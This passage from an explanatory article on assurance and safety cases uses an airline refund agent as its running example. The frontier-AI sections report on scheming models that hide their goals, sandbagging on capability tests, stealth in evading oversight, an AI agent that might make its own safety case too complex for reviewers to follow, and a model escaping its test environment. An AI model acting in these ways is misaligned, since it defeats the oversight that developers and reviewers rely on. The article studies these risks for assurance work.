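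| They cover separate parts of the risk | Average them, weighted by share of the risk | Wrong payments (60% of the risk, 90% confidence) and disclosures (40%, 95%): 92% |
| They may overlap completely | Take the highest | Two tests that use the same requests (95% and 90%): 95% |

The method then multiplies the result by the confidence that the claims relate in the stated way. If the airline were 90% sure that its tests and its review were independent, its 99.5% confidence would fall to just under 90%. This is odd, because the tests alone justify 95%, and adding the review should not reduce that even if it overlaps completely with the tests.

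### Words, probabilities and degrees of belief

Many reviewers describe their confidence as "high" or "moderate". This is quick, but people interpret the words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion, who disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. Numbers can also mislead. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals.

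A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows show which claims depend on which, and each claim has a table of probabilities. It can represent shared causes. For example, arrows could run from one box for the booking records to both the claim about the agent and the claim about the payment check. The disadvantage is that someone has to supply all the probabilities.

A single probability also cannot distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence, since either might lead a reviewer to say 50%. *Belief functions*, from Dempster–Shafer theory, solve this by letting the reviewer leave some belief uncommitted. A reviewer might assign 0.7 to the fare records being right and 0.1 to their being wrong, leaving 0.2 uncommitted. The belief that the records are right is then 0.7, and the plausibility that they are right, which includes the uncommitted 0.2, is 0.9.

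*Subjective logic* describes an opinion with three numbers (belief, disbelief and uncertainty) that add up to 1. An analyst can calculate them from r observations that support a claim and s that count against it:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. Four observations on each side give 0.4 belief, 0.4 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty.

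*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies subjective logic to a whole argument. "Compositional" means that confidence in the whole follows from confidence in the parts and how they connect. Every claim, assumption and piece of evidence has an opinion attached. For each link, the analyst also judges how credible the conclusion would be if the premise were true, and if it were false. The calculation therefore accounts for weak reasoning as well as weak evidence.

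In their small example, the top claim had only 0.86 belief and 0.14 uncertainty even when they gave all the evidence full belief, because each link in the argument had an uncertainty of 0.05. With more realistic evidence, the top claim had 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that some of their calculations assume independent evidence. This is often unrealistic because several measurements may come from the same dataset or AI model. The number of judgements also grows as the argument gets larger.

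### Do the calculations give sensible answers?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve earlier techniques. Where they could, they reproduced each technique's published example and then altered it to see whether the answer still made sense. They found implausible results for nine. They could not test the other three this way because the published examples were missing or unsuitable.

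Graydon and Holloway found that one technique can mask unfavourable evidence. In an argument about 21 hazards, they changed the evidence about one hazard from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable. Support for the main safety claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. When they then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what was known about it, support fell to 0.08.

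With another technique, doubts about the list of hazards barely changed the result. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. A third technique checked whether there were records of the hazard analysts' competence, but not whether they were competent, so two incompetent engineers with complete paperwork could earn a very high score.

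Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical assessment. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. The technique's ratings differed from theirs by about one point, roughly as much as the students differed from their own earlier ratings. However, the researchers had used the same student ratings to set up the technique. The second technique was assessed by a survey, in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed, after watching a presentation, that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to use a critical system.

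Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound, so reviewers would already have rejected a case with such bad evidence. Their method also handles the hazard list sensibly, since 0.1% confidence in the list would put confidence in safety below 0.1%.

Their reply is less convincing for claims that are doubtful but not obviously false. With 19 claims at 95%, one at 50% and equal weights, their weighted average is still 93%. They concede that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. Herd and colleagues multiply opinions when every claim has to hold, so one bad claim lowers the result sharply, but a long list of good claims does too. They did not try Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples.

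These calculations are therefore more useful for finding weak points than for setting a pass mark. If the airline reports an overall figure, it should list its least certain claims alongside it.

### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent report by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the safety case had not prevented the accident.

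The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the Haddon-Cave review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The review's central finding, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, was that with proper skill and care the safety case's authors would have identified the fire risks, and the aircraft would not have been lost.

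Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes the failings of the Nimrod safety case. About 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one. The case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and very hot pipes were close together. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

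An airline could repeat these mistakes with its refund agent. Consultants might write the case from the supplier's documents without speaking to the staff who correct the agent's errors, and managers might sign it because the agent had worked well so far.

In his review, Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable, but recommended that organisations write shorter ones in-house, with the help of the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to emphasise that they are for managing risk and should not assume safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases.

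The Nimrod accident alone cannot show how often safety cases fail, but Haddon-Cave notes that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. Witnesses criticised operators for relying on outside consultants, and auditors for following the paperwork without checking what happened in practice.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

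*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds. It is one of Leveson's main criticisms of safety cases, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) compares those criticisms with Haddon-Cave's. An engineer whose job is to argue that the refund agent is safe has a reason to collect successful tests and explain away failures. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown that producing a case without this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

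Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider this criticism credible, though they reject some others, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. One practitioner, in a mailing-list reply to Leveson titled *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, sees no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases and no difference between their approach and that of assessors in civil aviation, but this is only one person's impression. Still, developers who want approval have a motive to look for favorable evidence under any system of regulation.

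The main reply to Leveson is that independent reviewers and a deliberate search for defeaters can counteract the bias. This reply is reasonable, but the people who prepared the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and still missed the danger. Reviewers also need enough time and knowledge to find problems, and the authority to reject the case. A team assigned to write a countercase has a clearer reason to look for faults than an adviser helping to finish the document.

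### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

The evidence that assurance cases work is weak. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence for safety cases as a tool of regulatory oversight. Habli and colleagues add that researchers have not established whether most other safety activities work either. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) found that little was known even about safety experts' views of the benefits and difficulties of using them.

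Much of the support is still anecdotal, like the story of the offshore operator's pipework. Field studies are difficult because, as Graydon and Holloway point out, accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential. They suggest testing confidence calculations in three ways:

- whether different people reach similar results from the same argument
- whether different acceptable arguments about the same system give similar results
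- whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents

An experiment could test more directly how an assurance case affects reviewers' decisions. Two groups of reviewers would receive the same evidence about an agent with planted flaws, and one group would also receive an assurance case. The researchers would compare how many flaws each group found and how often each group wrongly approved the agent.

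### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

A good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this may no longer be true, because AI can produce a coherent document that nobody at the company understands. AI-drafted hazard worksheets have already looked sounder than they were. An AI agent inside a company might also influence its own assessment, for instance by making the case too complex for reviewers to follow.

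Barrett and colleagues therefore propose assessing the decision-maker as well as the case. The company first extends the assurance case into an "understanding basis". In it, the company, among other things, identifies deliberate simplifications, explains why they are accurate enough for the decision, and compares the case with outside knowledge.

The decision-maker then writes a "personal understanding statement" about the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to consider. They must show that they can reason about each of these subjects, explain it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and revise it.

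For the refund agent, an examiner might ask the responsible manager what would happen to the assurance case if the airline raised the payment cap. The examiner could also ask the manager to defend the case without AI assistance, or to find the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument. The manager could rely on a statistician for the error rate, but would have to justify that trust. The manager would also list anything they did not understand and say whether the decision depended on it.

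Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios. In one, a team of four spent 12 weeks playing experts and decision-makers at a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They could not justify using the agent as first planned, so they added safeguards and instead considered whether to invest in further controls and evidence. Preparing the understanding statements also revealed gaps in the team's knowledge, even though its members had worked on the case themselves.

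In the other trial, the team only sketched how the method might apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. They used this trial to explore how the method would change when the uncertainty and stakes were much higher.

The trials suggest that people can apply the method and that it can prompt useful changes. But nobody took the tests of understanding that the team designed. The team also had no evidence yet for the new safeguards, so it could not assess confidence or residual risk. The method's developer supported the team, and no comparison group used an ordinary safety case.

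We therefore still don't know whether the tests would identify a manager who approved an AI-written case without understanding it. Researchers could find out by giving managers a case with planted contradictions and checking whether those who did well on the tests were more likely to notice the contradictions.

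## Do these methods work for frontier general-purpose models?

The airline's refund agent only handles refunds, and most of the mistakes it could make are ones clerks have made before. But the language model inside it can do far more. Buhl, Sett and colleagues noted in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that frontier systems could already help with cyberattacks and showed early signs of manipulation and deception. A company that builds a frontier system also has to consider whether the system could help with weapons or evade human control.

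### What is different about a frontier model?

The airline can describe its agent's operational envelope in a few lines, but a frontier model has no single intended use. Its developer has no operational profile to sample test requests from, and a failure rate measured on coding questions is poor evidence about medical ones. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) adds that safety engineers usually assess harm from a system's intended use, not from adversarial use. This excludes much of what worries people about frontier models.

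Developers also discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Nobody specifies a model's skill at finding security flaws the way an engineer specifies what a payment tool can do. Developers have to test for such skills, and they can miss one by giving the model poor instructions or the wrong tools. The list of hazards is therefore provisional even if the model never changes.

The worst harms, such as a pandemic that AI helped to cause, have no failure history either, so a developer cannot estimate their likelihood from past cases. A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence of safety. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a model that has run for six months without a catastrophe has only an even chance of running for six more without one, and by then the developer may well have replaced it.

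The usual definition of risk, probability multiplied by severity, is hard to apply to the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The risk would then be infinite too, even after a safeguard cut the probability by 99%, so the safeguard would seem to achieve nothing. They suggest using the ALARP principle, but this doesn't solve the problem by itself, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit. Someone still has to put a finite value on the harm or set a limit on its probability.

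### Inability, safeguards and trustworthy behaviour

In an *inability argument*, the developer claims that the model lacks the capability needed to cause the harm. This is the simplest kind of argument for a frontier model because it doesn't require knowing the model's goals or its users' intentions. But attackers can keep trying. If a model succeeds at an attack in 1% of independent attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a 1% success rate would take 299 failures in a row, as it did for attacks on the refund agent's access control. After 12 failures in a row, testers could rule out only rates above about 22%.

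In a *safeguards argument*, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm but claims that filters, monitoring, restricted access or human review would prevent it. The main evidence comes from tests in which people try to defeat the safeguards. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) suggests dividing the overall system into subsystems, such as an agent and the classifier that monitors its outputs. The developer first argues that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, then that they are unlikely to do so by interacting. The second step addresses common-cause failures, which can occur, for instance, when copies of one model serve as both workers and monitors.

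A developer can also argue from *trustworthy behaviour*, claiming that the model would not cause the harm even if it could. This is hard to support because a model might behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. Researchers worry especially about *scheming*. *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (Apollo Research, 2024) describes this as an AI system hiding its true capabilities and objectives while covertly pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers did not intend. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1% through extra training. That is a large improvement, but a model that schemed in 1% of a million real tasks would still scheme 10,000 times.

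*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a more ambitious argument of this kind. In debate training, AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who was more convincing. The sketch rests on four claims:

- The system has become good at debate.
- Being good at debate implies that it is mostly honest.
- It will not become significantly less honest in use.
- The setting in which people use it can tolerate some errors.

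The link between winning and honesty looks the hardest to establish, since a skilled debater can also win by misleading the judge. The argument allows for some errors, so it may be enough for a research assistant whose colleagues check its work, but not where one false answer could be catastrophic. The sketch also depends on solving research problems that were open when it appeared.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

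In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was an inability argument, which in outline ran:

```
CLAIM: Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not cause
severe harm even if it were misaligned
└─ AND
   ├─ To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both
   │  top human-level stealth and situational awareness
   └─ Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these
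```

Stealth here is a model's ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is its knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests on tasks that stood in for real sabotage.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case separately and noted their doubts. Then they analysed its scope, traced ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three countercases. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

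The reviewers found the top claim too vague to check. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The paper also contained no model of the system and did not make clear whether the claim covered the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" might have meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google. The possible harm is much greater if it meant all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Gmail.

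#### Does severe harm require stealth?

DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers found two clear counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the normal controls on a system with great reach, without any stealth.

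CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could cause repeated disasters without being caught. But the CrowdStrike failure is enough to refute the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind could repair the argument by showing that Gemini had no access to any system where a single change could do so much damage. That would make it partly a safeguards argument, though, and the reviewers were already unsure which kind of argument it was.

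#### How much did the tests show?

The reviewers then weighed DeepMind's test results using the idea behind confirmation measures. They gave their answers in words rather than numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
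| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show situational awareness in DeepMind's tests | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The safety case depends on the broader claims, which have only weak support. One reason is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. DeepMind offered no proof that Gemini had not done this. Sandbagging is a particular problem for tests of stealth and situational awareness because it requires some of both, so a model with these abilities might deliberately fail the tests. Evaluators cannot tell from the scores alone whether a model that fails is sandbagging or is too weak to do so.

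#### How fair was the review?

The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and releasing its tests, and found its reasoning more explicit than that of most public justifications for frontier models. They think its gaps reflect the state of the field. Some may only be gaps in what DeepMind published, since the company could have a system model or a fuller risk analysis that the reviewers never saw. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or written it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision.

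The review is better evidence that outside scrutiny is useful than that Assurance 2.0 is. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the method, and no other team reviewed the same case without it. The team noticed many of the problems on its first, unstructured reading, although it had studied the method the week before. The reviewers who knew most about AI and safety assurance noticed the most problems.

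### How an inability argument expires

DeepMind expected its case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers object that this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable. They also point out that a developer spends those months trying to add the abilities that would invalidate the case. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful, and so do planning and understanding what other people believe, both of which contribute to stealth.

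Inability arguments about cyberattacks can quickly stop holding. In November 2024, researchers at what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), which gives a structured way to argue from inability that the risk from a model's offensive cyber abilities is acceptable. The argument depends on the model failing tests that resemble real attacks.

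In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had compromised the hardest of these in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", so even the people who build such tests find it hard to predict how long an inability argument will remain valid.

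Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the conditions favoured the model. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

For an inability argument, though, testing without safeguards is right, because the claim is that the model would be harmless even without them. OpenAI could hardly make that claim about either Astra model now, and would have to rely on safeguards or trustworthy behaviour instead. Anyone who had assumed that the next generation would fail where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed would have been wrong. This doesn't make the template wrong, and it is still useful because a developer who tried to complete it for GPT-6 Astra would find that the necessary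 evidence did not exist.

### Do frontier safety cases start too late?

Safety engineers and alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, disagree about how to write safety cases for frontier models. Feakins and colleagues, siding with the engineers, argue that researchers writing about frontier models use the name and reputation of safety cases without following enough of the method. If the methods differ too much, the success of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is no longer a reason to expect them to work for AI.

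They mainly object that frontier safety cases neglect development. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because test planes did not crash. Frontier cases tend to start from a finished model and rely on tests that found nothing wrong with it. Clymer and colleagues, for example, focus on the decision to deploy a model, though they say developers could adapt the framework to decisions about further training.

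Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal, a well-known hazard, becomes a hazardous event only when the damage could reach billions. Engineers would normally record the hazard first and then estimate how bad the consequences could be. Feakins and colleagues also find a gap in AISI's cyber template, where a claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

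They sketch an alternative that covers two dangers: deceptive models and models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer must describe its controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. In the weapons example, the model learns dangerous knowledge from training data that is too extensive to clean completely, so the developer uses training on human feedback to discourage harmful answers. This is imperfect, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users more.

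A case like this would give reviewers much more to examine than a set of test scores, but it is an illustration that nobody has applied to a real model. A record of careful decisions is also weaker evidence for an AI model than for an aircraft, so tests have to count for more. Aircraft designers can calculate how a change to a wing will affect the load it can bear, but AI developers cannot yet predict nearly as well how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour.

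Researchers also disagree about when evidence about the developer's organisation matters most. Feakins and colleagues say that *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, implies that arguments about organisational and training culture are relevant only to low-capability systems. Feakins and colleagues think such evidence matters more as models become more capable and remain opaque. Both positions have some force, since evidence of a good safety culture cannot show that a very capable model is harmless, but evidence of a bad one is a reason to doubt the rest of the safety case.

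The engineers' position on timing has gained ground. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them. A safety case that begins at deployment would not cover a model that broke out of its test environment during training.

### Do safety cases improve people's reasoning?

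Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that these methods work for frontier general-purpose models. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people's beliefs less accurate, and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Leveson similarly criticizes safety cases for inviting confirmation bias.

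Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Clymer's example is a problem too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing the problem, yet it would occur about 100 times in ten million real conversations. A team that only collected test results might never do this calculation, but it would be hard to avoid when justifying a claim about real use.

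The same post concedes that asking people to argue for safety can encourage motivated reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, so it should not compete with collecting evidence. Their reply is a sound argument against cases written at the end to defend a decision, but it doesn't remove the bias, because someone who wants approval can also choose which risks to investigate during development. Clymer's testimony is one person's experience, and none of these writers supports their argument with an experiment.

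### Is the underlying theory missing?

Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, makes a different objection. Long accepts safety engineering as a discipline, but argues that anyone who applies it to a highly capable AI system immediately faces unsolved scientific problems. Long thinks these are the same problems that researchers study in *agent foundations*, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals, make plans and act on the world.

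Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, which usually encloses the parts of the world the designer controls. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for risks beyond anyone's control. For the refund agent, the boundary would enclose the parts the airline controls. It is harder to draw for an agent that can write software and leave it running on other people's computers, because whether that software is part of the system depends partly on what an agent is.

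The DeepMind review suggests that some of the difficulty is a matter of documentation. DeepMind needed no new theory to state which tools Gemini could use and which employees could use Gemini. The reviewers also complain that tests observe behaviour, while the safety claim is that the model lacks dangerous abilities. Theory matters more here, because better documentation would not resolve this mismatch.

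Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes a proposal that companies should halt development whenever outside auditors find a safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to make unprincipled judgements under strong pressure to let development continue, and would end up approving dangerous models. Westover adds that a rule about deployment would do nothing about thieves who steal the recipe for a model before its release. Westover would rather slow AI research directly, for example by keeping models out of AI research for six months after their creation, while researchers develop a science of risk assessment.

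If no compelling safety case is possible, a strict auditor would reject every case, and the rule would stop dangerous models. Westover's prediction therefore depends on auditors accepting cases that aren't compelling. That is plausible, given how the Nimrod's safety case was approved, but it is an objection to weak institutions as much as to safety cases. The point about theft applies even if the auditors are perfect.

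### Safety documents for training runs

OpenAI has moved partway towards the engineers' position. On 28 September 2026, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

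Bu's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI Issues Safety Guidelines for AI Training"), describes the guidelines in more detail. The documents have to cover training that discourages misaligned behaviour, containment of the model, and real-time monitoring. A different member of the team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time, training stops automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI is supposed to investigate the cause and publish its findings.

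These rules address several of the objections. The argument starts before the model is finished, as Feakins and colleagues want, and the dissent report partly serves as a countercase. The automatic pause is probably the strongest measure because it doesn't require anyone to make an unpopular decision under pressure, though it works only if the monitoring detects the problem. The vetoes offer weaker protection because the people who hold them work for the company that wants to train the model, so the vetoes don't resolve Westover's worry about incentives. OpenAI was still introducing the measures when it published the guidelines, and the guidelines are not evidence that the measures work.

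Outside review is one way to deal with those incentives. In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and in March 2026 it reviewed one on Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers of DeepMind's case regard METR's reviews as the closest work to their own. One difference they name is that their own contact with the developer was limited. With closer contact, they say, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing risk analysis and system model before spending more time on it.

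The speed of a review matters because frontier models change often. The DeepMind review took three months and covered only one round of criticism, with no revised case to check. DeepMind had expected its argument to cover new models for only four months.

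## What keeps the justification valid when the system changes?

The assurance case for the refund agent covers version 7 as used on the airline's website by passengers who write in English. Its evidence can stop being valid when any of these conditions changes. A new model or a reworded prompt can alter the agent's behaviour, and a new tool gives it new ways to fail. A new data source or group of users brings inputs that nobody tested. The airline therefore has to notice changes, retest whatever they affect, and learn from the failures that still occur.

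### Changes that users cannot see

Ferrario and Hatherley study *update opacity*, which occurs when even expert users cannot tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. The developer may have kept no usable record of the change, or the record may be inaccessible to users or too technical to help them. In their invented example, a hospital system recommends where to treat stroke patients. The developer retrains it after a scanner upgrade, and its overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors who had learned when to trust the earlier version are now relying on outdated experience.

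Announcing every update would overwhelm the doctors, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The developer measures several properties of the system at deployment and after each update, and tells users when the combined difference exceeds a set limit, even if the system still meets its requirements. This seems sensible, but it covers only the properties the developer measures. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would not announce the stroke update.

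A supplier may change a model without telling the airline that rents it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers' software reaches a model, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the possible first words of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers flagged only large, abrupt shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details.

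Most endpoints don't reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) instead used prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model changes which word it usually produces. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a provider's public notice that it had switched to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year, which the airline could easily afford. After an alarm, the airline would still need to run broader tests to find out whether the change affected refunds.

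A supplier can also degrade its service by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. At first, the company had trouble distinguishing complaints about the problem from normal variation in user feedback.

### Deciding what to retest

Engineers can often show that a change to conventional software affects only one part of it. This is much harder with a language model because a prompt can influence every answer. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, to make answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the tool write worse code, and the company removed it four days later. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from prompt changes. Engineers would have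 to test each version on about 2,300 separate tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 80% to 77%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

An assurance case helps the airline decide what to retest. It links each claim to its evidence, so the airline can trace which evidence depended on the old arrangement:

| Change | What to retest or reconsider | What probably still holds |
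|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt | Error rate on every kind of request | Tests of the payment check and access control, which are separate programs |
| New tool that issues hotel vouchers | Hazards of the tool, and requests in which the agent might use it | Tests of access control, if the tool cannot open bookings |
| Access for travel agencies | Hazards, error rate and disclosures for agencies' requests | Results for individual passengers |
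| Higher payment cap | Expected losses, and the decision to accept them | Measured error rate |

Fully retesting a new model would take about 2,000 hours, because staff would have to recheck about 40,000 answers at three minutes each. The airline can avoid much of this work by giving both versions the same recorded requests. If the new version pays the same sum as the old one, and staff have already checked that sum, they don't need to recheck it. If the versions disagree on 400 requests, the checking takes 20 hours. This method works less well for disclosures, because the wording of the replies will differ even when the payments match. It also adds no evidence about kinds of request that are missing from the recordings.

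Gradual release limits the damage from anything the tests miss, and InfoQ lists it among the measures Anthropic adopted. Suppose a new version of the refund agent makes a serious error in one request out of 100. It would make about 23 serious errors in its first week if it handled all the traffic, but about one if it handled 5%.

### How soon would a monitor notice?

Suppose the agent's serious error rate doubles from one to two in 10,000. The airline should then expect 24 serious errors a year instead of 12. Because the counts vary by chance, the alarm level has to be high enough that an unchanged agent would rarely reach it. The table uses the lowest alarm level that keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%, assuming that errors occur independently and staff find all of them:

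| Time observed | Expected errors before and after doubling | Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 and 2 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 3 months | 3 and 6 | 7 | 3% | 39% |
| 6 months | 6 and 12 | 11 | 4% | 65% |
| 12 months | 12 and 24 | 19 | 4% | 87% |

If the airline checked every month and raised the alarm at four errors, it would take seven months on average to notice the doubling. By then the agent would have exceeded the target by about seven serious errors.

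The airline should therefore also track *precursors*, which are more common events that tend to come before serious errors. They include near misses, such as overpayments that the payment check blocks, and overrides, in which staff reverse the agent's decision. Suppose the check blocks 12 overpayments in a normal week. If these double too, the airline can compare 24 with 12 after one week, instead of waiting a year for the same comparison with serious errors.

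This works only if the precursors and the serious errors increase together. An outdated fare rule might cause wrong payments that are still below the fare paid, so the check would block no more payments than before. Overrides can also become less common because staff have stopped paying attention.

### Drift detection and its cost

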